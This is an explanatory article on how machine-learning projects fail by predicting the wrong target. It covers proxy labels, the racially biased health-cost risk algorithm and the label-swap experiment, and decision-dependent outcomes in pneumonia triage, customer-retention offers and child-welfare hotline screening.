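# How deployed machine learning projects fail by solving the wrong problem

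## How a goal becomes a prediction target

In machine learning, developers collect records of past cases, and a training procedure searches them for patterns that can be used to make estimates about new cases. Banks use the resulting models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate. Some of these projects fail even though the model accurately predicts what it was set to predict, because the developers chose a different quantity from the one that the organisation, or the people affected by its decisions, needed.

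Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent welfare claims, but fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish from a file. According to Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), the department used inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy for fraud. Inaccuracies include honest mistakes as well as deliberate ones.

The problem is older than machine learning. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published an essay on it in 1975. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), describes a health insurer that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained, but those who received too much mostly kept quiet, so the measure missed most overpayments and new clerks soon learned the office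 rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, adapted Kerr's title to algorithms and argued that bias from a mismeasured target is harder to detect than other kinds. The parallel is close but not exact, because clerks adjust their conduct to a reward, whereas a training procedure adjusts a model's parameters to a recorded outcome. In both cases, though, the goal has influence only through the measure. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, disputed Kerr's word "folly", replying that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. A mismatch between target and goal therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, since an organisation may know that its target covers only part of what it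 wants and look after the rest by other means.

### From goal to decision

Problem formulation means turning a practical goal into a task that developers can train a model on. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists three of the choices involved: what to predict, from which inputs, and for which population. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, include another choice, how a prediction turns into a decision.

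A hypothetical school district has two schools of 1,000 students each. In each school, 100 students need a counsellor's help. Only the first school has a counsellor. The district wants a model that will find all 200 of these students.

Sometimes the goal itself is open to dispute. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount would sway each applicant. Suppose it splits one needy student's $20,000 scholarship into four awards for wealthier applicants, who pay the rest of the tuition themselves. Over four years the university can come out $240,000 ahead. A model that does this well serves the university's goal exactly. The poorer student lost out when the university set that goal, before anyone chose a prediction target.

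The district's next difficulty is that none of its files has a column for "needs help". Need is a construct, something people care about but cannot observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness as other examples, and points out that measuring a construct requires assumptions about how it relates to what can be observed.

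The district does have a record of which students teachers referred to a counsellor. A referral is a plausible proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. It is also already in the database, which is usually a large part of why a proxy is chosen. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call such a choice a "target of convenience". Other proxies would have picked out other people. An employer looking for "good" sales staff might predict sales figures, as in Passi and Barocas's example. It might instead predict who will rarely be late, but Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, notes that this could count against poorer applicants who live further from work, however well they do the job. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach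 insist that it is a matter of degree and must be argued for with several kinds of evidence.

Once the district has settled on referrals, "referred to a counsellor" becomes the target variable, the quantity the model will predict. Each student's recorded value, 1 for a referral or 0 for none, is that student's label. The other columns (attendance, grades, disciplinary record, school) are the features. Training adjusts the model so that the outputs it computes from the features come as close as possible to the labels.

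The trained model gives each student a score between 0 and 1. To turn these scores into decisions, the district must set a threshold, say 0.5, and choose what to do for students above it, which here means offering support. Barocas and colleagues show that a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest wrong classifications when the score is the true probability of the label. If missing a student is worse than making a needless offer, the threshold should be lower.

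### Why accuracy cannot reveal a wrong target

Suppose that teachers in the first school refer exactly the 100 students who need help, while teachers in the second school refer no students because there is nobody to refer them to. Suppose also that the model predicts referrals perfectly.

| | Students | Need help | Teachers referred | Model flags | Needy students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
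| School with a counsellor | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| School without one | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Developers test a model by its accuracy, which is the share of cases kept out of training where its prediction matches the recorded label. Another common measure, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the accuracy is 100 per cent and the AUC is 1, even though the model has missed every student in the second school who needs help.

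The test couldn't have caught this, because the test labels come from the same teachers and referral system as the training labels. When training and test data share a labelling error, Passi and Barocas write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes." Even if the district could check the predictions against actual need, the overall accuracy might mislead. The model is right about 1,900 of the 2,000 students, or 95 per cent, but most students need no help, so the district would also have to measure what share of the 200 who need help the model found.

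Putting the same point in symbols shows which remedies cannot work. Let X be a student's features, Y the label and Y* the construct. A common way to train a model is to search for the score r(X) that minimizes the average squared error, (Y − r(X))². Suppose teachers referred 30 of 100 students with identical features. If the model gives all 100 the score r, their average squared error is 0.3(1 − r)² + 0.7r², which is smallest at r = 0.3, the share with a referral. In general, as Barocas and colleagues explain, the best score under squared error is E[Y | X], the expected label given the features.

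The district wanted E[Y* | X], the expected need given the features. The distance between what it wanted and what it gets has two parts:

E[Y* | X] − r(X) = (E[Y* | X] − E[Y | X]) + (E[Y | X] − r(X))

The last bracket is ordinary estimation error, which more records and better training methods shrink towards zero. The bracket before it is the gap between construct and label. It doesn't contain the model, so more data of the same kind won't close it. For a needy student in the second school, E[Y* | X] is 1 and E[Y | X] is 0, and another ten years of records from that school would only add more zeros.

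A flawed label does not always create a gap between the prediction target and the goal. Jacobs and Wallach compare two ways of measuring height. Ruler errors tend to fall on both sides of the truth and average out over repeated measurements. Heights reported on dating websites are skewed upward, because both men and women exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. If a proxy differs from the construct only by random noise like the ruler's, which averages zero and is unrelated to the features or the construct, then E[Y | X] equals E[Y* | X] and enough data will compensate for the noise. The problem is error that follows a pattern, and in the district the pattern is as strong as it could be.

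Extra features do not reliably help either. Suppose that needy students look the same in both schools on every feature except the school itself, and that nobody else looks like them. If the developers delete the school from the features, the model can no longer tell needy students at one school from those at the other. It gives all 200 of them a score of 0.5, the average of their labels, and everyone else 0. Its mean squared error against the labels rises from 0 to 0.025, but its error against need falls from 0.05 to 0.025. With the threshold at 0.3, it would flag exactly the 200 needy students.

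Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved a general version of this. Their running example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Consider two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same record, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its forecast of arrests but can worsen its forecast of crime. Their condition for leaving a feature out is that, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. A feature with no remaining correlation with the true outcome, like the school in the district example, can also qualify. Checking the condition requires some knowledge of the true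 outcome, which developers usually lack. The district would have to know, or guess, that referrals were missing because the school lacked a counsellor, not because its students were healthier.

### Where formulation goes wrong

The referral label is a wrong proxy for need. It differs from need for every needy student in one school and for none in the other. This produces label choice bias, the systematic error that arises because a proxy differs from the construct more for some people than for others. The best-known real case is an American algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need for care.

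A district that noticed the problem might switch to an outcome it cares about directly, such as failing the school year. The records of that outcome could still mislead it if some students had already received help. Suppose all 100 needy students in the first school would fail without help, and counselling saves 60 of them. The records show 40 failures, so a model trained on them would put the risk for such students at 40 per cent, when their risk without a counsellor is 100 per cent. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this problem, in which past decisions changed the recorded outcomes, from faults in the proxy itself, though a project can have both.

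The district may also have needed no prediction. Anyone can see that the second school has no counsellor, and hiring one would let its teachers refer students as teachers at the other school already do. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) used a mathematical model to compare allocating help by individual predictions with allocating it by the overall statistics of a school, hospital or neighbourhood. Individual prediction did better only when inequality between these units was low and the budget was high. The district, with equal need at its two schools and enough money to help 200 students, is fairly close to the case that favours prediction. If 180 of the 200 had been in one school, the district might have needed only that school's average.

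People who study these failures disagree about the main cause, and four views recur. Some blame the label and think developers can replace it, for instance with a survey of students in both schools, without changing the rest of the project. Others think the model was built to predict the wrong thing, because the district must decide whom counselling would help, and even a perfect forecast of who will struggle doesn't settle that. A more sceptical group objects to what Barocas and colleagues call predictive optimization, the use of machine-learning predictions about individuals to decide how to treat them, and holds that for some decisions no choice of target would make it acceptable. A fourth group thinks formulation gets too much of the blame, because more projects fail from poor data, weak predictions and staff who never use the tool than from a badly chosen target.

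## The view that the label was wrong and can be replaced

People who blame the label think the project is easy to repair, because developers can replace the label, retrain the model and keep the rest. The best-known defenders of this view are Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher, and Sendhil Mullainathan, a computational scientist. Their main evidence is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

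Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so outsiders have to guess from the outputs what went wrong. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), however, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome its developers had trained it to predict. They also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient was.

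### The programme and the score

The hospitals ran "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Because benefit is hard to estimate, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they predict need instead. Obermeyer and colleagues adopt that assumption. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, and this algorithm was among the largest.

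The team studied primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. In hospital records, 6,079 patients described themselves as Black and 43,539 as White. Many appeared in more than one year, which gave about 100,000 patient-years. All had insurance, 71 per cent through commercial policies and the rest through Medicare, the federal scheme that mainly covers older people.

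The algorithm calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers had excluded race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information on each patient and considered whether to enrol them.

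The hospital treated the score as a measure of health need, but the label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Spending is a convenient label because it's in many datasets and the data doesn't need cleaning, Obermeyer told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. It also tracks illness fairly well, since sicker people cost more to treat on average.

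### Right about cost, wrong about illness

The team's main test was calibration. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. With R for the score and Y for the outcome, that means:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The equation can hold for one outcome and fail for another, so the result depends on which outcome the tester uses as Y. When Obermeyer and colleagues used the following year's costs, the algorithm came close to passing, and an auditor who tested only costs would have found little sign of racial bias. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

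The team then counted active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile of the score, where the hospital identified patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the team calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6 per cent for blood pressure and 30 per cent for HbA1c.

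To measure the effect on selection, the team simulated a hospital in which equal scores meant equal health. They replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The 46.5 per cent figure shows how large the gap was, and a real model with a better label would close only part of it. The swaps rely on the illnesses patients actually had in the coming year, which no model knows in advance. They also bring in only Black patients, although some White patients below the threshold were presumably sicker than some of those above it.

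The gap arose because Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. On average Black patients cost more, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they were also a good deal sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Less of the spending on Black patients went to inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit with patients getting treatment late.

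A better forecast of cost can't correct for that difference. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in a White patient and $1,500 in a Black patient. A White patient with six conditions and a Black patient with eight will both cost $12,000, so improving the cost model would only bring their scores closer together, and a perfect model would give them the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of reason for the lower spending. Black patients are more often poor, and poverty makes care harder to use even for people with insurance, because they may live far from a clinic or be unable to leave work or children. Race can also affect care directly, through how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. The best evidence they cite for a direct effect is an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took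 up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. How much each reason contributes can't be determined from the hospital's data, but this hardly matters for the argument about labels, because spending understates illness either way.

### Three labels, one dataset

If the label caused the bias, changing only the label should change who gets selected. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the data, using the same method each time and again leaving out race. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They then tested all three on the remaining third, looking at the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

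| Label used in training | Top group's share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the other two. Their predictive performance differed by three to five percentage points, so a developer comparing them on that measure might reasonably have picked any of them. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Since the patients, features and training method were the same, the label must account for the difference. This is better evidence than most criticism of algorithms provides, because it measures the effect of one design choice in isolation.

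The team contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, the researchers and the developer kept the sample, features and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent.

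The 84 per cent refers to recorded illnesses among patients with equal scores, not to the number of patients who entered a programme or whose health improved. Part of the gain may also be circular. If the health half of the index was itself a count of chronic conditions, the new model was partly tested on what it was trained to predict, and any model looks good on such a test. In 2019 the new label was still an experiment, which the researchers hoped to bring into a later version of the product.

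Even so, the result supports the claim that relabelling can take little work, at least when a better label is available. The hospital had already recorded its patients' illnesses, and nobody needed a new sample or a new statistical method. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable", though they added that producing good labels takes deep knowledge of the field, skill in extracting the right data and room to experiment. The school district in the earlier example has no record of need at its second school, so it would have to survey students before it could retrain its model.

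People who hold this view also think the problem is widespread. When the Society of Actuaries assessed ten of the most widely used health risk algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. In PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, Mullainathan said it was "truly inconceivable to me that anyone else's algorithm doesn't suffer from this." Outside medicine, the paper mentions hiring models that predict supervisors' ratings and policing models that predict recorded crime. Researchers have since tried new labels for tax audits, knee pain and social media ranking. These examples make it plausible that convenient labels do a lot of damage, but they don't establish what share of failed projects a new label would have saved.

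### What a record of a stroke measures

Cost is an easy label to criticise because it is obviously about money. A diagnosis looks safer because a stroke, for example, is a physical event, and a model that predicts strokes would seem to have the right target.

Two years before the hospital study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argued that this confidence is misplaced. Health data, they wrote, measure neither the outcomes nor the features perfectly, so a model trained on them can reproduce the errors of human judgment and even magnify them. Stroke shows how. As *Lost in Thought* (2017), an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, points out, a stroke reaches the records only through a series of human decisions. The patient has to seek care, a doctor has to order a test, and someone has to make the diagnosis. Leaving aside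 false diagnoses, the label's probability is a product:

P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(seeks care | stroke) × P(tested | stroke, seeks care) × P(diagnosed | stroke, tested)

In each of two hypothetical groups, 10 people in every 1,000 have a stroke. In the first group, 90 per cent of those people seek care, doctors test 90 per cent of those who come, and the test leads to a diagnosis 95 per cent of the time, so the records will show about 7.7 strokes per 1,000 people. In the second group, the rates of seeking care and testing are both 70 per cent and the diagnosis rate is the same, so the records will show about 4.7. A model that fits these records well will rate the first group's risk about 65 per cent higher than the second's, although the true risks are equal.

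Economists use the term "moral hazard" when people use more of something because someone else is paying, as insured patients may do with medical care. A stroke is more likely to be recorded if the patient sees doctors often, so signs of frequent visits help a model predict recorded strokes even if they have nothing to do with blood vessels in the brain. A hospital that follows the model's scores will then send more care to people who already use a lot of it. Doctors' errors can perpetuate themselves in a similar way. If doctors wrongly fail to test certain patients, those patients' strokes go unrecorded, the model gives similar patients low scores, and doctors who trust the scores test them even less.

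In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) found that Florida emergency departments missed strokes roughly twice as often in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because doctors tested Black patients less. A model trained on the diagnoses from those visits would learn from labels that omit many of the strokes.

The same research suggests that a wrong label can sometimes be replaced with a better one. Philip and Ozkaya could identify many of the strokes missed on the day of the visit because a patient's later history often reveals that a stroke took place. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk on heart attacks, Obermeyer (2023) asked which variable a model is really predicting, and how one would get the data "if money were no object". One candidate on the slides was troponin, a protein that blood tests can detect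 after damage to the heart. A troponin result depends less on a doctor's opinion than a diagnosis does, but it exists only for patients whom a doctor decided to test. The label therefore still depends on a human decision, and part of the original problem remains.

### Whether a count of illnesses is any better

The 2017 argument also applies to the label Obermeyer and colleagues used as the alternative to cost. A chronic condition is counted only if a doctor has diagnosed and recorded it, which is more likely for patients who see doctors more often. This makes regions where people visit doctors frequently look sicker in Medicare records than they are. The label in the experiment also depended on access because it counted conditions that flared up during the year, and a flare-up goes unrecorded if the patient stays at home.

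This is a much bigger problem for replacing cost with the count than for the case against cost. If Black patients have less access to care, the count probably misses more of their illnesses, and the true gap at equal scores was larger than the team reported. The blood tests and blood pressure readings support this because they measure the body directly, although they too exist only for patients who had them taken. The finding that the cost model underestimated Black patients' illness is therefore fairly secure.

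But training a new model to predict the count of recorded conditions would reproduce some of the same error. The model could be perfectly calibrated on that count and still underestimate Black patients' health needs, as the old model did despite being nearly calibrated on cost. For the same reason, the true reduction in bias may have been smaller than 84 per cent, and the size of the difference can't be measured from recorded conditions.

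A plain count of conditions also gives very different illnesses the same weight. The hospital's list included arthritis and an underactive thyroid along with heart failure and kidney failure, so two patients with three conditions each may need quite different amounts of help. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single precise way to measure health. Their case for relabelling still holds, because a new label only has to be better than the one it replaces, but a developer who has changed the label once shouldn't assume the work is finished.

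### Whose objective the label served

The explanation so far is that the developers made a mistake: they wanted to predict need but predicted cost. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), a version of the study presented at a conference nine months earlier, instead attributes the bias to a difference between what private organisations want and what society wants. According to the paper, hospitals and insurers think of health needs in terms of cost, and from their point of view the algorithm was "being appropriately optimized". Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people other than those who made the decision.

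If this account is right, calling the label wrong assumes that the buyers wanted something other than a cost model. They may have wanted exactly that, like the university in Passi and Barocas's scholarship example, which got the tuition revenue it wanted at a poorer student's expense. A better label would then exist, but the buyers would have little reason to adopt it, and showing them the bias would not change that. The developer's cooperation in 2019 is some evidence against this bleak reading, although it came with a good deal of public attention.

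The published paper is milder. It calls cost a reasonable choice, because the programmes aim partly to save money, but argues that total cost is a poor target even for that purpose. Care management saves money mainly by preventing medical crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost also includes many expenses that nursing can't prevent. A payer hoping to save money should therefore focus more on emergency visits and hospital stays.

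The label experiment can roughly separate bias caused by a mistake from bias caused by a conflict of interest. If the payer wants to reach the patients who generate avoidable costs, it would do better with the avoidable-cost model, whose top group accounted for 21.5 per cent of those costs, compared with 18.7 per cent for the total-cost model's top group. Switching models would also raise the Black share of the top group from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. This part of the bias looks like a mistake, since correcting it would serve the payer's purpose as well as the patients'.

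Switching again, from avoidable cost to chronic conditions, would raise the Black share by another 5.7 points, to 26.7 per cent. But the group's share of avoidable costs would drop back to 18.2 per cent. The payer would now be giving something up to reach sicker patients, and no analysis of the data can settle whether it should. On these figures a little over half of the difference between the cost model and the illness model came from a target that was wrong even for the payer. The rest reflects a disagreement about what the programme is for. (The split is only approximate, because a patient can run up large emergency bills that the programme could never have prevented.)

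### The vendor's reply and the regulators

The Science paper didn't name the algorithm or its developer, but news reports identified the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. In a statement carried by Healthcare Finance News, Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", but called both their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model misleading. It said health systems should select patients using many pieces of information besides the cost model, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

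The researchers agree that the model predicted cost well, but they think cost was the wrong thing to predict. Optum's point about doctors is a better one, because a flawed score does less harm if someone corrects it. Obermeyer and colleagues had checked whether doctors did. The hospital enrolled 1.3 per cent of the sample, and 19.2 per cent of those patients were Black. If it had enrolled the same share of patients at each score level but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and the paper's own test finds the difference compatible with chance (p = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9 per cent. Doctors at this hospital therefore corrected little of the bias, if any. They might have corrected more if they had known what the score measured.

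Optum's reply also shows how a vendor and its customer can both avoid responsibility for a label. The vendor can say that it sold a model of cost and that the customer chose to treat cost as need, while the customer can say that it bought a standard product for selecting patients. Scientific American asked eight large health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all declined to comment.

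New York's regulators treated the vendor as responsible. Soon after the study appeared, the state's financial services and health departments opened an investigation and wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. The letter called the discriminatory results "unlawful in New York", whether or not they were intended, Fierce Healthcare reported in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. As of 2026, no outcome appears to be public.

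Later measures covered insurers' use of AI in general. At the end of 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI. *What's in NYDFS Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (Gaul and Potesky, 2024) describes it as an outline of how states can use existing powers to govern the way insurers develop, buy and use AI systems. New York went further in July 2024. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, the state told insurers to assess their AI systems for unfair discrimination and to look for a less biased alternative if an assessment shows a disproportionate effect on a demographic group. It also made insurers responsible for tools they buy from vendors.

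The duty to look for alternatives could push insurers towards better labels, since the 2019 experiment produced two less biased models from the same data. But the New York letter covers underwriting and pricing, which means deciding whom to insure and at what premium. A hospital choosing patients for extra nursing does neither, so the letter would not have applied to the case that made label choice well known.

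## The view that the model answered the wrong question for the decision

When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with illness, they kept the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. Researchers in marketing and in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with the effects of actions, think this is often the real mistake. They argue that even when the label records exactly the outcome people care about, the model predicts that outcome under the decisions people made in the past, but the user needs to know what would follow from a new decision.

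### Two customers and three quantities

A phone company can text some of its customers an offer that might stop them leaving. Let Y be 1 if a customer leaves and 0 otherwise, X be what the company knows about the customer, and T be 1 if the customer got the offer and 0 otherwise. Y(0) is the value Y would take without the offer and Y(1) is the value it would take with the offer, and the company can observe only one of the two for each customer.

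A model trained in the ordinary way on past records estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among customers with features X. That is the right quantity for predicting how many customers the company will lose next year if it keeps making offers as before. To decide which customers it can safely ignore, the company needs E[Y(0) | X], the risk that a customer will leave without an offer. To decide who should get a limited number of offers, it needs E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], how much an offer changes that risk, which marketers call uplift.

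Suppose a customer who is moving abroad has an 80 per cent chance of leaving, whatever the company offers. A wavering customer has a 40 per cent chance of leaving without the offer and a 10 per cent chance with it. If 90 per cent of wavering customers got the offer in past years, their recorded leaving rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13 per cent.

| Customer | Recorded risk | Risk without the offer | Risk with the offer | Uplift |
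|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving abroad | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Wavering | 13% | 40% | 10% | −30 points |

The uplift is negative because Y counts departures. If a company ranks customers by recorded risk or by risk without the offer, it will start with the people moving abroad, and 100 offers to them will keep nobody. The same number of offers to wavering customers would keep about 30. Better prediction can't help, because every figure in the table is already exact.

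Recorded risk is also misleading in the same way as the school district's records of who failed the year, which counselling had changed. Wavering customers look loyal because the company kept making them offers. If it stops because their recorded risk is only 13 per cent, 40 per cent of them will leave. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), which tests whether language models allow for this problem, calls it decision dependency, meaning that past decisions changed the outcomes in the records. An audit of the labels would find nothing wrong, because the customers really did stay.

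### Patients who survived because doctors treated them

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for people who don't need a hospital, safer. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The project team still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

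The reason was a rule found in another model, one built from readable if-then rules. It said that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This pattern was real, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived only because doctors kept them in the hospital.

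The team knew several ways to remove the asthma error from a neural network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients or deleting the asthma feature. But they worried that the network contained similar patterns they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they had received aggressive treatment. The team chose logistic regression, where anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

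Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, so that doctors can inspect and edit each part. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843). Asthma again appeared to protect patients, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, adds heart disease to the list. Nobody had noticed the patterns other than asthma in the 1990s, because the rule-based system happened to produce no rules about them.

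The dangerous models never reached patients, but the case is good evidence that an accurate model can contain this error. The team caught the asthma rule because any doctor would have found it absurd, and they might have missed a wrong pattern that sounded plausible. Editing the model is also a rough repair. Setting the weight on asthma to zero treats asthma as having no effect on risk, but Caruana and colleagues believe that asthmatics outside hospital face a much higher risk than other patients. Estimating the right weight would require records of asthmatics who did not get the intensive treatment.

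### Estimating the risk without the intervention

If enough people did go without the intervention, the developers can train the model on them alone. The justification takes two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality holds if, among people with the same features, those who got the intervention would have had the same average outcome without it as those who did not get it. The second holds because, for people who did not get the intervention, the recorded outcome is the outcome without it.

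Suppose the phone company has records of 1,000 wavering customers. It made the offer to 900, of whom 90 left, and made no offer to the other 100, of whom 40 left. A model trained on all 1,000 gives a 13 per cent risk of leaving, while a model trained only on the 100 gives 40 per cent, which is the correct risk for customers who get no offer.

The first equality assumes no hidden confounding, which means that X includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome without the intervention. The assumption would fail if the company's staff skipped customers who sounded happy on the phone and kept no record of how anyone sounded. If 20 per cent of those 100 happy customers leave, and about 42 per cent of the other 900 would have left without an offer, the true average is still 40 per cent, but the method gives 20 per cent. Nobody could detect the error from the records, because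 they don't show what the 900 would have done without an offer.

The method also needs overlap, which means that every kind of person the model will score must have had some chance of going without the intervention. If doctors had sent every asthmatic patient to intensive care, there would be no records of asthmatic patients with T = 0, and the model would have to extrapolate from people without asthma. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) suggests leaving out cases where the past decision was nearly certain, on the grounds that staff already know what to do with them. This would have been sensible for the pneumonia patients, since the hospital could have kept admitting everyone with asthma and used the model for the rest.

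A third, less prominent assumption is that treating one person doesn't change another person's outcome. It might not hold for phone customers if they follow their friends to a new network.

Uplift makes heavier demands, because the company must also know what happens with the offer:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 1] − E[Y | X, T = 0]

The customers who got the offer and those who didn't must now be comparable in how they would act with the offer and in how they would act without it. Every kind of customer must also have had some chance of getting the offer and some chance of not getting it. A company that hands out offers at random meets both conditions by design.

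### Calls to a child-abuse hotline

Child welfare agencies in the United States receive more than 4 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect. For each call, a worker must decide whether to "screen in" the case, which means opening an investigation. A model for this decision should estimate what will happen if nobody investigates, but many of the recorded outcomes come from families that agencies investigated and sometimes helped.

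Coston and colleagues compared two models using over 30,000 hotline calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each with more than 1,000 features. They trained one on all the calls and the other only on those that workers had screened out. Both predicted whether someone would call the hotline about the child again within six months.

Which model looked better depended on the test. Against the recorded outcomes of all calls, the winner was the model trained on all calls. On the screened-out calls alone, the two did about equally well. But screened-out calls aren't typical, so Coston and colleagues also estimated how the models would have done on every call if workers had investigated none of them. For each call they computed

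s(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] × (Y − s(X))

where s(X) is the estimated risk without an investigation and π(X) is the estimated probability that workers would investigate a call like this one. For an investigated call, T is 1, the second term vanishes and only the estimate s(X) remains. For a screened-out call the second term corrects the estimate by its actual error, and the correction counts for more if workers would usually have investigated such a call. With π(X) at 0.8, one screened-out call stands in for five. Statisticians call the method doubly robust, because the averages come out right if either s or π is right. On this test the model trained only on screened-out calls did better, and the other one underestimated risk.

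The team ran the same comparison on 100,000 artificial cases, for which they knew both possible outcomes. The ordinary test picked the wrong model there too, while the doubly robust estimate came closest to the truth. Both outcomes can't be known for a real family, so the team looked at what social workers did later. If half of all calls were screened in, roughly the rate at the time, the model trained on all calls would have missed nearly 50 per cent of the cases in which workers went on to remove a child from home. The model trained on screened-out calls would have missed 27 per cent. In predicting removal, the model trained on screened-out calls had an AUC of 0.62, and the model trained on all calls had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

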